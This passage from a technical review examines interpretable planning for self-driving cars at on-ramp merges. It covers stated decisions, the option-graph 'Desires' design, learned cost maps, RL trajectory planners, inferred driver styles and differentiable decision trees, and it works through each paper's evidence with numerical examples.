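Other versions include sideways movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a training reward of 1 if the written intention matches the trajectory on both axes of motion, and 0 if it does not or if the software cannot parse the text. *DriveMA* (2026) translates both the stated manoeuvre and the trajectory into coarser labels before comparing them, because a trajectory alone cannot confirm every fine distinction. But a label for the ego vehicle's own motion would not distinguish merging behind the blue car from merging behind the green one. To distinguish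 them, Φ would also need the identity of the car directly ahead when the ego vehicle crossed the lane marking.

A stated decision can be unfaithful even when the say-do gap is small. A planner could compute a trajectory for any reason, apply Φ to it and display the result. The say-do gap would be zero, but a passenger would learn nothing from the display about why the planner chose that trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which monitors this kind of consistency while the car drives, repeats a warning from research on language models that stated reasoning can be an after-the-fact rationalisation. A more informative test is to force the decision to a different value and see whether the trajectory changes with it.

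### Learned Desires and a calculated trajectory

Engineers can also build the planner so that the trajectory has to come from the decision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, split the policy into a learned part and a part that involves no learning:

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi_\theta^{(D)}$$

The learned part, $\pi_\theta^{(D)}$, maps the traffic situation to a set of "Desires". A conventional optimiser, $\pi^{(T)}$, then turns the Desires into a trajectory. The Desires are a target speed, a sideways position, and a label for each of the other vehicles. The position runs from 1 to 4 in half steps, where whole numbers are lane centres and halves are lane markings. The labels are "give way", "take way" and "offset" (keep a distance).

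For the 30-metre gap, the Desires might be to drive at 10 metres per second in the centre of the main lane, give way to the blue car and take way from the green one. These are more specific than "merge", but the optimiser still determines where in the gap the car ends up.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the design with a double merge, in which cars enter a shared stretch of road from the left and the right, and some from each side must cross to the other. A car that fails to cross in time leaves on the wrong side. The ego vehicle receives its required exit side 300 metres before the merging area and observes the position, speed and heading of every car within 100 metres.

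The optimiser gives each candidate trajectory a cost, a weighted sum of its departures from the Desires. For speed, the cost is the squared difference from the target at each step. For another vehicle, the software predicts that vehicle's path and finds the point where the two paths meet. If the ego vehicle would get there at time $t_e$ and the other vehicle at $t_o$, the costs are

$$\text{give way: } \max(0,\ t_o - t_e + 0.5), \qquad \text{take way: } \max(0,\ t_e - t_o + 0.5)$$

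Changing the label from "take way" to "give way" changes which trajectories have low penalties. Reaching the meeting point 0.2 seconds before the green car carries a penalty of 0.3 under "take way" and 0.7 under "give way". Reaching it 0.6 seconds before the green car carries no penalty under "take way" and a penalty of 1.1 under "give way".

The optimiser can trade these costs against each other, but it must satisfy the hard constraints. It rejects any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. This ensures safety only if the predictions are right, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it always does. If the green driver accelerates unexpectedly, the optimiser has checked its trajectory against the wrong positions. The trajectories also cover only one second. A car at 16 metres per second needs two seconds to stop even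 when it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so a path that is clear for one second can still lead to an unavoidable crash.

With four neighbouring cars, there are 567 combinations of sideways position and labels, not counting the choice of speed. An option graph therefore breaks the choice into a sequence of small decisions. The planner first determines whether the car is in the merging area or still preparing for it, then whether to stay in lane or change. A car that wants to move from lane 2 to lane 3 can "go", which sets its position to 3, "push", which sets it to 2.5 and puts the car on the lane marking, or "stay" at 2. The planner then chooses whether to keep speed, accelerate or decelerate, and finally labels the other vehicles one by one.

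A log of one pass through the graph might read "merging area, change right, push, accelerate, take way from the green car". After a bad merge, an engineer could search the log for the step that went wrong. "Push" also has a fixed meaning, because the researchers wrote the translation from graph to Desires by hand. But a neural network with three hidden layers makes the choice at each step, and the log doesn't show why it chose "push". The opacity described in the previous section therefore remains, although each unexplained choice is smaller and better labelled.

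Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained these networks to imitate human drivers, then improved them by reinforcement learning in a simulator with two groups of cars. One group learned while the other served as its traffic, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The researchers name interpretability as an immediate benefit of the graph but do not test it. Their software was proprietary, and they published videos but no collision rates, so they describe the experiment as a demonstration.

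Companies still divide planners in similar ways. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, states that its learned planner generates several trajectories and a separate safety layer screens them for collisions. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Mobileye, the driver-assistance company Shashua now runs, is adding a slower layer for understanding context above the one that computes trajectories in real time.

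### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

The 2016 design keeps safety out of the learned part for a statistical reason. Suppose a policy crashes in a fraction *p* of merges, a crash gives a return of −*r*, and every other merge gives a return between −1 and 1. Crashes then lower the expected return by *pr*. A bold policy's ordinary returns can easily exceed a timid one's by 1, so *pr* must be at least about 1 for crashes to outweigh the benefits of boldness. The penalty *r* must therefore exceed about 1/*p*.

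A cautious policy might complete 90 per cent of its merges and never crash, while a bold one completes 95 per cent and crashes once in a million attempts. If a completed merge earns 1 and an abandoned one 0, training favours the bold policy unless the crash penalty is above 50,000. The penalty of 1 that Bouton and colleagues used would lower the bold policy's average score by only a millionth. Larger differences in return before the crash penalty would require a penalty of a million or more.

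Such a penalty makes the returns extremely noisy. The variance of the return *R* is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Crashes alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average square, and the average itself can be no further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \ \ge\ pr^2 - \big(pr + 1 - p\big)^2$$

With *r* = 1/*p*, the right-hand side is about 1/*p* − 4. If one merge in a million ends in a crash and the penalty is a million, the variance is therefore about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, although nearly all returns lie between −1 and 1. Estimating the policy's average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 100 million merges. Without crashes, 100 merges would be enough. Raising the penalty to 10 million multiplies the variance by 100, so the same estimate would take 10 billion merges.

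During training, a batch of 10,000 merges would contain no crash about 99 per cent of the time, and the algorithm would learn from it only how to merge faster or more smoothly. A batch with one crash would have an average return of about −100, and the crash would dominate the update. Actor-critic methods normally reduce noise by subtracting an estimate of the expected return, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't help enough because the estimate is just as noisy.

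Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, prove a related result for the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. If only a fraction ρ of the data is informative about safety, using all the data makes the variance of the gradient estimate at least 1/ρ times as large as using only the informative part. The proof assumes that the size of individual gradients does not depend on whether an event is rare. They propose training on critical events, including near misses, because near misses show how a car escaped a crash as well as what to avoid. This would keep safety inside the learned policy, so the variance argument alone does not prove that engineers must handle safety separately.

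Faster simulators have weakened the argument too. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) presents a simulator that produces 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. At 25 seconds per double merge, that is about 53 million merges an hour. If one merge in a million ended in a crash, the simulator would produce about 53 crashes an hour, and the 100 million merges would take just under two hours. However, that gives only one estimate for one fixed policy, and training needs a great many updates. At one crash in a billion, the level that the 2016 paper gives as an example, a single crash would take about 19 hours on average. The argument matters when engineers want a planner safe enough for the road, but it hardly applies to the merging policies described earlier that crashed in up to 2 per cent of simulated merges, because 1/*p* is only 50 at that rate.

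### Trajectories scored on a learned map

Other researchers did the opposite and made the scoring of trajectories visible, without naming a decision at all. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, trained a network that takes laser scans and a detailed road map and outputs a cost volume. This is a stack of maps of the surroundings, one for each of seven moments over three seconds, with a cost for every 20-centimetre square. The planner samples many trajectories that the car could physically drive, adds up the costs of the squares each one passes through, and picks the cheapest. With made-up costs for the 30-metre gap:

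| Candidate | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge close behind the blue car | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Merge into the middle | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Stay on the ramp | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The planner merges into the middle, and an engineer can see that it rejected staying on the ramp because of that option's cost after three seconds. The map does not show whether that cost of 6 reflects the end of the ramp, a stopped vehicle or something irrelevant that coincided with human merges in the training data.

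Nobody can write down the correct cost of a square of road, so Zeng and colleagues had no correct cost volume to train on. They used the trajectories of human drivers instead. For each recorded trajectory, the training compares the cost $\hat c^t$ of the human's position at moment *t* with the cost $c_i^t$ of a randomly sampled alternative *i*, and reduces

$$\max_i \sum_t \max\!\big(0,\ \hat c^{\,t} - c_i^{\,t} + d_i^{\,t} + \gamma_i^{\,t}\big)$$

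where *d* is the distance between the two positions and γ is an extra penalty if the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits something. If the human's position costs 2 and an alternative is 2 metres away with a rule penalty of 10, the training raises the alternative's cost relative to the human's until the difference is at least 12.

On recorded driving from several North American cities, 0.78 per cent of the planned trajectories overlapped another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 1.72 per cent for a network that imitated human trajectories directly and 2.21 per cent for a hand-written cost map. Because the driving was recorded, the other cars could not react to the plan.

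The network also outputs boxes around other vehicles and predictions of their movement, which Zeng and colleagues present as part of its interpretability. But a separate branch produces the cost volume. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020), Sadat, Casas and colleagues object that such a planner might ignore its own detections. One of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons fits this objection. Among versions trained without the rule penalty, teaching the network to detect vehicles only changed the three-second collision rate from 1.42 to 1.40 per cent. Adding the penalty then cut it to 0.78 per cent. An engineer who saw a correct box around a car could wrongly assume that the plan took that car into account.

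Sadat and colleagues closed this loophole by calculating the safety cost directly from the predictions. Their network divides the surroundings into squares of 40 centimetres and predicts, for every half second up to five seconds ahead, how likely each square is to contain a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. It subdivides vehicles into types such as oncoming and stationary, and includes road users hidden from view. For each trajectory, the safety cost is

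$$\sum_t \sum_c \big( \alpha_c P_{c,t} + \beta_c v_t M_{c,t} \big)$$

Here $P_{c,t}$ is the highest probability that a road user of class *c* occupies any square under the ego vehicle at moment *t*, and $M_{c,t}$ is the same probability for the ego vehicle plus a safety margin around it. The ego vehicle's speed is $v_t$, and the weights $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ are learned in training. The first term penalises driving into space that may be occupied, and the second penalises driving fast near it. Suppose the green car has a 5 per cent chance of occupying a square under the ego vehicle and a 20 per cent chance of occupying one within the margin. With weights of 100 and 2 and a speed of 10 metres per second, the cost is 5 + 4 = 9. At half the speed it is 7. Further terms cover traffic rules, comfort and progress.

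An engineer can therefore trace a rejected merge to a class of road user, a place and a moment, which the reward bars in the previous section do not show. In tests on recordings, 1.78 per cent of these plans overlapped another road user within five seconds, compared with 5.22 per cent for Zeng and colleagues' planner. Sadat and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions change what happens next, using 80 scenes where other cars emerged from hidden positions and did not give way. Their planner crashed in 9.8 per cent of the runs, compared with 18.5 per cent for a version that used predicted paths for each detected object.

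Both teams trained their planners by imitation. A high cost therefore means roughly that human drivers avoided such a trajectory, or that it broke a rule the designers had listed. These costs are not Q-values. Imitation also passes on bad habits. *Plan-R1* (2025) shows two imitation-trained planners that copied a human driver's speeding. Its own planner avoided speeding after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards.

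### Reinforcement-learning policies that output trajectories

*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a readable trajectory with reinforcement learning. Every tenth of a second, a policy trained with PPO in the CARLA simulator receives a bird's-eye image of the surroundings, drawn from simulator data, and outputs an acceleration and a sideways offset from the route of up to 3.5 metres. A formula then converts these into a one-second trajectory. The car keeps the chosen acceleration along the road, while its sideways motion follows a fifth-degree polynomial that matches its position, speed and acceleration at both ends.

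Before drawing the curve, the software checks that the car can reach the offset. With sideways acceleration limited to 3 metres per second squared, a car with no sideways speed can move at most ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 metres sideways in one second. If the policy's choice requires a larger movement, the software shortens it to 1.5 metres. On one set of CARLA routes, this check raised the share that the planner completed without a serious failure from 61 to 67 per cent.

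The check also limits what an engineer can learn from the trajectory. From the centre of a lane, requests to move 2 metres and 3.5 metres sideways produce the same curve, although the first would leave the car straddling the lane marking and the second would put it in the next lane. The engineer would need the policy's raw output to distinguish a partial move from a full lane change.

Lim and colleagues compared their planner with Roach, an earlier policy with nearly the same network that outputs throttle, brake and steering directly. On the same routes, Roach succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Both planners hit other vehicles 0.31 times per kilometre, so the new planner's higher success rate came from other improvements, such as getting stuck less often. In dense traffic in one of the simulated towns, the new planner hit vehicles 0.09 times per kilometre, compared with 0.38 for Roach. The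 only evidence that the trajectory "significantly" improves interpretability is one figure in which a green line shows the car's planned path. The researchers did not test whether the line helps anyone predict or explain the car's behaviour.

Before PlanRL, *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had already trained a reinforcement-learning planner to output trajectories, using nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving with its own simulator. The planner generates a trajectory for every combination of route and average speed, then chooses among them using a learned score and hand-written measures of safety, comfort and progress. Each trajectory therefore has a readable label, such as "left lane, medium speed". But the planner predicts the other cars' movements only once, at the start, and the predicted cars do not respond to the ego vehicle. In dense traffic, the forecast would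 never show the green car making room in response to the ego vehicle edging in.

Planning a readable trajectory for a separate controller to follow can also make the driving worse. *CaRL* (2025) showed this by feeding recorded human trajectories to three different controllers in nuPlan. Its own policy outputs acceleration and steering rate directly, so engineers have no planned path to inspect.

### What an engineer can check

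| Readable output | What an engineer can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stated in words | Whether the plan and the motion agree with it, using Φ | Whether it influenced the plan at all |
| Desires and option graph | Which step led to a bad merge, and whether the optimiser followed it | Why the network chose that step |
| Cost volume | Where and when a rejected path became expensive | What made that place expensive |
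| Predicted occupancy | Which class of road user raised the cost, where and when | Why the network expected a road user there |
| PlanRL's trajectory | Whether the path is drivable and clear of other cars for one second | Which manoeuvre it belongs to, and why the policy chose it |

Trajectories are usually more useful than decisions for assessing reliability. Software can measure a trajectory's distance from every other car before the car follows it, whereas a decision such as "merge behind the blue car" may be safe or dangerous depending on how the car carries it out. Decisions are more useful for judging strategy, such as whether a planner gives way too often, because a one-second trajectory may end before the manoeuvre is recognisable.

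A planner can also produce a sensible trajectory for unexpected reasons. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners barely changed their output when researchers severely corrupted the camera images, but reacted strongly to changes in the car's own speed. Zeng and colleagues compared their full planner with a simple network that received only the ego vehicle's past positions. After three seconds, the simple network's predictions were on average 2.03 metres from the human driver's actual position, compared with 2.35 metres for the full planner, though they led to more than twice as many collisions. Resemblance to human driving is therefore weak evidence that a planner took other cars into account.

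To find out whether the green car mattered, an engineer has to change an input or an intermediate value and recalculate. In the occupancy planner, the engineer can set the green car's predicted occupancy to zero and add up the costs again, which gives an exact answer because the rest of the calculation is explicit. In the 2016 design, the engineer can switch the label from "take way" to "give way" and see how the trajectory changes, but has to alter the network's input to learn why it produced that label. PlanRL has no readable step between the image and the two numbers it outputs, so the engineer can only erase the green car from the image and run the whole policy again.

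## Hidden driver states learned from recorded and simulated merges

Some planners include the readable step that PlanRL lacks. They use the traffic to estimate a few latent states that people can name, such as "this driver is making room", and base their decisions on those states. An engineer who wants to know why the car merged ahead of the green car could look up which state the planner had estimated for the green car's driver. *Interpretable Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Highway On-Ramps* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) proposed a planner of this kind whose states come from a statistical model of merging.

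A hidden driver state explains a planner's decision only if its name describes it accurately and the policy acts on it, and a planner can meet either condition without the other.

### Three states fitted to courteous merges

The statistical model combines a hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixture regression (HMM-GMR). An earlier study with the same lead author fitted it to 789 courteous merges, in which the main-lane driver lets the other car in, from INTERACTION, a public dataset of recorded driving. The study described each merge by four observed variables and used the model to infer a few hidden states from them without labels.

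A hidden Markov model assumes that the merge is always in one of *K* states, and that the next state depends only on the present one. The regression part gives each state its own typical values and its own relation between what a driver faces, *x*, and what the driver does, *y*. In the standard form, the belief $h_k$ that the merge is in state *k* follows

$$h_k(t)\ \propto\ \Big(\sum_j h_j(t-1)\,a_{jk}\Big)\ \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \mu^x_k,\ \Sigma^{xx}_k\big)$$

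where $a_{jk}$ is the probability of moving from state *j* to state *k*, and the last factor measures how well the new reading fits state *k*. The predicted behaviour averages the states' separate predictions, weighted by belief:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_k h_k(t)\Big[\mu^y_k+\Sigma^{yx}_k\big(\Sigma^{xx}_k\big)^{-1}\big(x_t-\mu^x_k\big)\Big]$$

Here μ stands for a state's averages and Σ for the way its variables vary together.

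A made-up example has two states, one input (the length of the gap) and one output (the merging car's acceleration). Gaps average 14 metres in the "opening" state and 8 metres in the "closed" state, with a standard deviation of 2 metres in both. The probability of "opening" starts at 0.6, and either state persists with probability 0.9, so the probability of "opening" at the next reading is 0.58 before the gap is measured. The gap measures 12 metres, which is about 4.5 times as likely under "opening" as under "closed", and the probability of "opening" rises to 0.86. If drivers facing a 12-metre gap accelerate at 0.8 metres per second squared in "opening" and brake at 0.4 in "closed", the model predicts an acceleration of 0.63 metres per second squared.

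The states are not known in advance, so the fitting has to estimate them and their statistics together. The usual method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the averages and transition probabilities. It calculates how probable each state is at every moment of every recording, recalculates the averages and transition probabilities weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. No round makes the recordings less likely under the model, but a different first guess can lead to different states, and the modeller also has to choose *K*.

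The study of courteous merges used three states to describe a merge. The states follow the decision as it develops, so they are stages of an interaction, not types of driver. The researchers report that the model predicted behaviour accurately.

Accurate predictions are better evidence that the model fits the data than that its hidden states are named correctly, because the predictions would be identical if the states were called 1, 2 and 3. Naming a state "yielding" adds a claim about the other driver, and testing that claim takes evidence from outside the model. For example, researchers could compare the states with labels given to the same recordings by people who hadn't seen the fitted states, or check whether the state predicts something the model never received, such as brake lights.

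The choice of recordings also limits which states the model can learn. A model fitted only to courteous merges has no state for a driver who refuses to make room. When such a driver appears, the probabilities of the model's three states must still add up to 1, so the display could show a confident answer that is wrong.

### What the merging policy receives

Wang and colleagues use HMM-GMR to turn the traffic around the on-ramp into an interpretable state. A second latent model then compresses that state, keeping the task-relevant information, and a deep reinforcement-learning policy chooses the action. They report that the planner balanced safety and efficiency well in challenging on-ramp merges.

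The compression puts an unnamed layer between the named states and the action. If the compressed state contained only the sum of the first two beliefs, beliefs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give the policy the same input, 0.9, as beliefs of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An engineer who saw "state 1" in one merge and "state 2" in another might explain the two merges differently, although the policy received the same input both times. The engineer could test whether the policy distinguishes the named states by moving probability from one to another and checking whether the compressed state and the action change. Good driving would not show this, because the planner could drive well in either case.

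### A latent state drawn as a picture

Engineers can keep a large latent state instead of a few named states, and train a second network to translate it into a picture. Chen, Li and Tomizuka did this for general town driving in *Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the CARLA simulator with 100 other vehicles on about 6 kilometres of road. Their car receives a camera image and a laser scan, each reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A network summarises these and the earlier observations in a latent state *z* of 288 numbers. The policy and a decoder both take *z* as input, and the decoder draws a bird's-eye picture of the lanes, the route, the ego vehicle and the cars around it.

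The environment model learns by increasing a sum of three terms at each step:

$$\log p(x_t\mid z_t)+\log p(m_t\mid z_t)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,x_{t+1},a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big)$$

The first term rewards a latent state from which the network can reconstruct the sensor images *x*. The second does the same for the bird's-eye picture *m*, using the correct picture supplied by the simulator during training. The third trains the latent state to support forecasts as well. It penalises the difference between two estimates of the next latent state, one that uses the new sensor data and one predicted from the current state and the car's action *a*.

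Chen and colleagues compared their planner with four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, most of which barely learned to drive. Their planner did much better, and so did a version trained to reconstruct only its sensor data, without the correct pictures. The advantage over the standard algorithms therefore doesn't depend on the readable picture, and it isn't evidence that the policy bases its decisions on what the picture shows.

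To measure interpretability, the researchers compared decoded pictures with correct ones over 10,000 frames. The average difference was 0.032, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This average can be low even if an important car is missing from a decoded picture, because most of each picture is road and background. If another car covers 4 by 8 pixels, leaving it out changes at most 96 of the picture's 12,288 colour values and adds less than 0.008 to that frame's error.

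The failure cases are more useful to an engineer. In one, the car hit another vehicle at a junction, and the decoded picture showed no vehicle there. In the other, the car hit a vehicle that was partly in its lane, but the picture showed that vehicle entirely outside the car's lane. Chen and colleagues suggest that low sensor resolution caused the first error and that the second situation was too rare in training. A reward bar could not have shown whether the planner failed to detect the other vehicle or detected it and risked a collision.

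Even here, the decoder may instead have failed to draw a vehicle that the latent state contained. Or the policy may ignore a car that the picture shows correctly, just as Zeng and colleagues' planner could ignore its own detection boxes. For example, if the latent state were just two numbers, the decoder might draw the green car from the first while the policy brakes according to the second. Both of Chen and colleagues' checks compare pictures with the simulator's ground truth, so they don't test whether the policy depends on the pictured car. Testing that would mean changing *z* until the car disappears from the picture, then seeing whether the action changes.

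### Drivers labelled by the simulator

*Reinforcement Learning with Latent State Inference for Autonomous On-ramp Merging* (Tabrizian, Huang and Wei, 2024) presents L3IS, a merging agent whose policy directly receives each nearby vehicle's driving style, labelled "aggressive" or "cooperative", along with its speed and two position coordinates. One network, trained with PPO, sets the acceleration, and another, trained by deep Q-learning, decides whether to change lane. A safety check can override both. It predicts positions one step ahead, assuming that the other vehicle holds its speed, and if the ego vehicle would end up too close, it cancels any lane change and brakes.

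The styles come from a classifier that Tabrizian and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated runs, in which the ego vehicle acted at random and the simulator supplied each driver's true style. The classifier was right 96.34 per cent of the time on test data.

This simulator defines each label by a range of top speeds and a range of minimum time gaps to the car ahead. Aggressive drivers have top speeds of 10 to 13 metres per second and minimum gaps of 0.1 to 0.7 seconds. Cooperative drivers have top speeds of 8 to 11 metres per second and minimum gaps of 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. If the simulator draws both settings evenly and independently, someone who knew them exactly could identify the style about 98.6 per cent of the time, so the classifier is already close to the limit. Its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would classify real drivers, who don't come in two separate groups. "Cooperative"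 also means something different here than in Bouton and colleagues' simulator, where the cooperation level determined whether a driver made room for the ego vehicle.

Tabrizian and colleagues criticise earlier work for giving the policy drivers' true styles during training, which would be impossible on a real road. Their own policy never uses the true styles, but their classifier needs them, so their method still has the same problem.

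The agent trained for 360,000 steps on a simulated five-lane highway, with traffic volumes taken from recordings of US Highway 101. Over 1,000 test runs, it merged successfully 99.90 per cent of the time and never crashed. In the few failures, it did not merge in time. A baseline with the same two learning networks but neither the style estimate nor the safety check succeeded 90.88 per cent of the time. The safety check alone might account for most of the nine-point difference. The researchers also plot a version without the safety check, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the style estimate, but they give no final success rate for it.

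One reason to expect a modest effect is that the classifier uses the same observation the policy already receives, so it adds no information about the other drivers. It only makes explicit a pattern that the policy could have learned. In Bouton and colleagues' method, by contrast, the belief about each driver builds up over time from how that driver reacts.

### Merging on old observations

In this design, the ego vehicle learns about its neighbours by radio from the vehicles themselves, and messages can arrive late. A second version of the agent, AL3IS, therefore receives the last observation that has arrived together with every action it has taken since. With time steps of a tenth of a second, a delay of one second adds ten past actions. The policy can then learn to allow for its own movement in the meantime. Tabrizian and colleagues tested both versions with fixed delays:

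| Delay | AL3IS success | L3IS success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 93.84% | 78.94% |
| 2 s | 86.36% | 82.17% |
| 3 s | 81.26% | 79.19% |
| 10 s | 61.93% | 64.39% |
| 15 s | 59.56% | 56.97% |

The extra input clearly helps at one second. From two seconds on, the difference is small compared with the variation between results. Tabrizian and colleagues attribute most of the added collisions to the safety check, which keeps using old positions. At 12 metres per second, traffic moves more than two car lengths in a second. The simulator assigns each driving style only once, so the style is still correct a second later. An engineer could therefore read an accurate label for the green driver while the planner misjudges the green car's position.

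At 12 metres per second, a car covers the simulated 150-metre main lane in 12.5 seconds. With a delay of 15 seconds (bottom row), the agent therefore has almost no information about the traffic it is merging into, yet it still succeeds nearly 60 per cent of the time. A good part of the success in this scenario, including in the other rows, evidently requires no information about other drivers or their styles.

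### Styles found in recorded traffic

Outside a simulator, drivers' true styles are not available to learn from. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, instead used a clustering algorithm to sort drivers recorded on a Californian freeway into three groups, which they call aggressive, normal and conservative. The algorithm grouped drivers by the average, maximum and variability of their speed and acceleration.

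The algorithm returns three groups because the researchers set that number. Average speed also depends on the traffic, so the same person might be classed as conservative in a queue and aggressive on a clear road. A merging planner should distinguish slow traffic from cautious drivers, because slow traffic will speed up when the queue clears, while a cautious driver may keep leaving gaps.

Qiu and colleagues partly allow for this by calculating two cooperation scores between 0 and 1. One reflects the driver's style and own motion, and the other the current distances and relative speeds. A learned weight α combines them:

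$$c=\alpha\,c_{\text{style}}+(1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{situation}}$$

With scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and a weight of 0.3 on the first, the result is 0.38, and an engineer can see that the current situation outweighed the driver's reputation. But training adjusts both scores partly to improve the planner's lane-change decisions, so they can drift towards anything that helps with that, whether or not it reflects the driver's willingness to make room.

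The model correctly classified 96.98 per cent of cases as lane changes or lane-keeping. Always predicting lane-keeping would have scored 69 per cent, the share of lane-keeping cases among the 5,295 two-second samples. The model therefore reproduces human choices well, but this accuracy does not validate the cooperation score. The natural test of that score is whether drivers with high scores later open a gap more often.

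### Evidence that a policy uses the state

*Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) gives the cleanest comparison of merging with and without knowledge of the other car's intent. In its simulation, a car on the main lane follows one of four plans: hold its speed, move left, speed up or slow down. It carries out the plan at one of three randomly chosen places. One merging policy receives the plan from this car, and another receives zeros instead. The main-lane car behaves the same way with both policies, which are trained by deep Q-learning with the same reward.

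Mahajan and Zhang report more reliable and more efficient merging with the announcement. Since that input is the only designed difference, a consistent improvement means the policy acts on it. The same comparison could be run on L3IS by keeping the safety check and removing only the style estimate. However, an announced plan is always true and reveals something the policy can't yet observe. A planner that has to infer the plan may be wrong, or may detect too late that the green car is speeding up.

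Improvement is harder to interpret when the inference is part of the policy's training. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) describes five reinforcement-learning designs that infer drivers' traits and intentions in different ways, using true labels from the simulator. The paper notes that these labels provide an additional training signal. They can therefore improve the network's general representation of traffic even if the policy never uses the inferred trait to choose an action.

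For one particular merge, an engineer can change the state and run the policy again. This is easy in L3IS because style is one number per vehicle. The engineer can switch the green driver from "cooperative" to "aggressive", leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the car still merges. Tabrizian and colleagues report no such test. Switching a driver from "aggressive" to "cooperative" would need care at 12 metres per second, because no cooperative driver in the simulator goes that fast, and the policy may react arbitrarily to a combination that was rare or absent in training.

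Planners that calculate their actions from an explicit belief avoid much of this uncertainty. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) describes one that does not use reinforcement learning. It updates its belief about other drivers by Bayes' rule and chooses movements partly to reduce its uncertainty about them. An engineer who saw only the trajectory might mistake a small move towards the main lane for an attempt to merge, when the planner was testing whether another driver would react. The engineer can tell the difference by inspecting the belief, and can also change the belief and recompute the action.

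*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports collision rates for another planner of this type, which infers whether an approaching car will yield. It had no collisions in 20 simulated on-ramp merges, while two comparison planners crashed in 2 and 5 of their 20. When the other car did not yield, the planner detected this and waited. Twenty merges is a small sample. A planner that crashes in one merge out of ten would still complete 20 without a collision about 12 per cent of the time.

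Some recent reinforcement-learning work does not label what the latent state represents. *CARGO* (2026), which trains several automated cars to merge together, encodes the history of their interactions in a shared latent estimate. An engineer needs a tool like the probes in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) to read such an estimate, and finding information with a probe does not show that the policy uses it. What a network learns about other agents can also be specific to those it trained with. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), agents in a simple cooperative navigation task encoded where their partners were heading in a form that could be read out, but they consistently failed when paired with agents they had not trained with.

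## Simulation experiments with policies and safety filters built to be readable

A policy with named inputs, such as a driver's style, still uses a neural network to turn those inputs into an action. Engineers can replace the network with a decision tree small enough for a person to read in full, or they can keep the network and limit its actions with readable rules. Such rules can explain why the car avoided a dangerous action, but not why the network made its choices.

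### How reinforcement learning trains a decision tree

A decision tree tests one input against a threshold, such as whether the gap is longer than 12 metres, and branches on the result. After a few tests it reaches a leaf, which contains the action. Reinforcement learning often improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, which works poorly with an ordinary tree. Moving the threshold from 12 to 12.01 metres usually doesn't change the action, so the algorithm has no information about which direction is better.

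A differentiable decision tree softens each comparison. Node *i* gives a probability of branching left,

$$y_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha(w_i\cdot x-b_i)\big)}$$

where *x* is the list of inputs, $w_i$ holds their weights at this node, $b_i$ sets the threshold and α sets the sharpness. The action is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. A small change to a weight now changes the action slightly, so training works. But nobody can read the result, since every node uses every input and every leaf affects every action.

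Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, then hardened it by keeping only the largest weight at each node and turning each probability into a yes or no. Hardening can change the policy drastically. In a lane-keeping task in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), soft trees averaged 465 points and their hardened versions about −43,500. The hardened trees were in effect different policies, so they could not have explained the soft ones faithfully.

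Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, avoid the conversion with Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), which are already hard during training. The algorithm uses the soft version only to calculate how to adjust the weights. For each hard choice, the software computes

$$h=h_{\text{hard}}+h_{\text{soft}}-\text{stop}(h_{\text{soft}})$$

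where "stop" makes the software treat a value as a constant in that calculation. The two soft terms cancel, so the tree acts on the hard choice, but the soft term still shows which way to move each weight.

Suppose a node has inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 2 and 1, and *b* is 1. The node drops the second input because its weight is smaller. Since 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 is above zero, the tree branches left. In effect, the node checks whether the first input exceeds 0.5. Training continues to adjust the unused weight, so the second input can replace the first if it becomes more useful.

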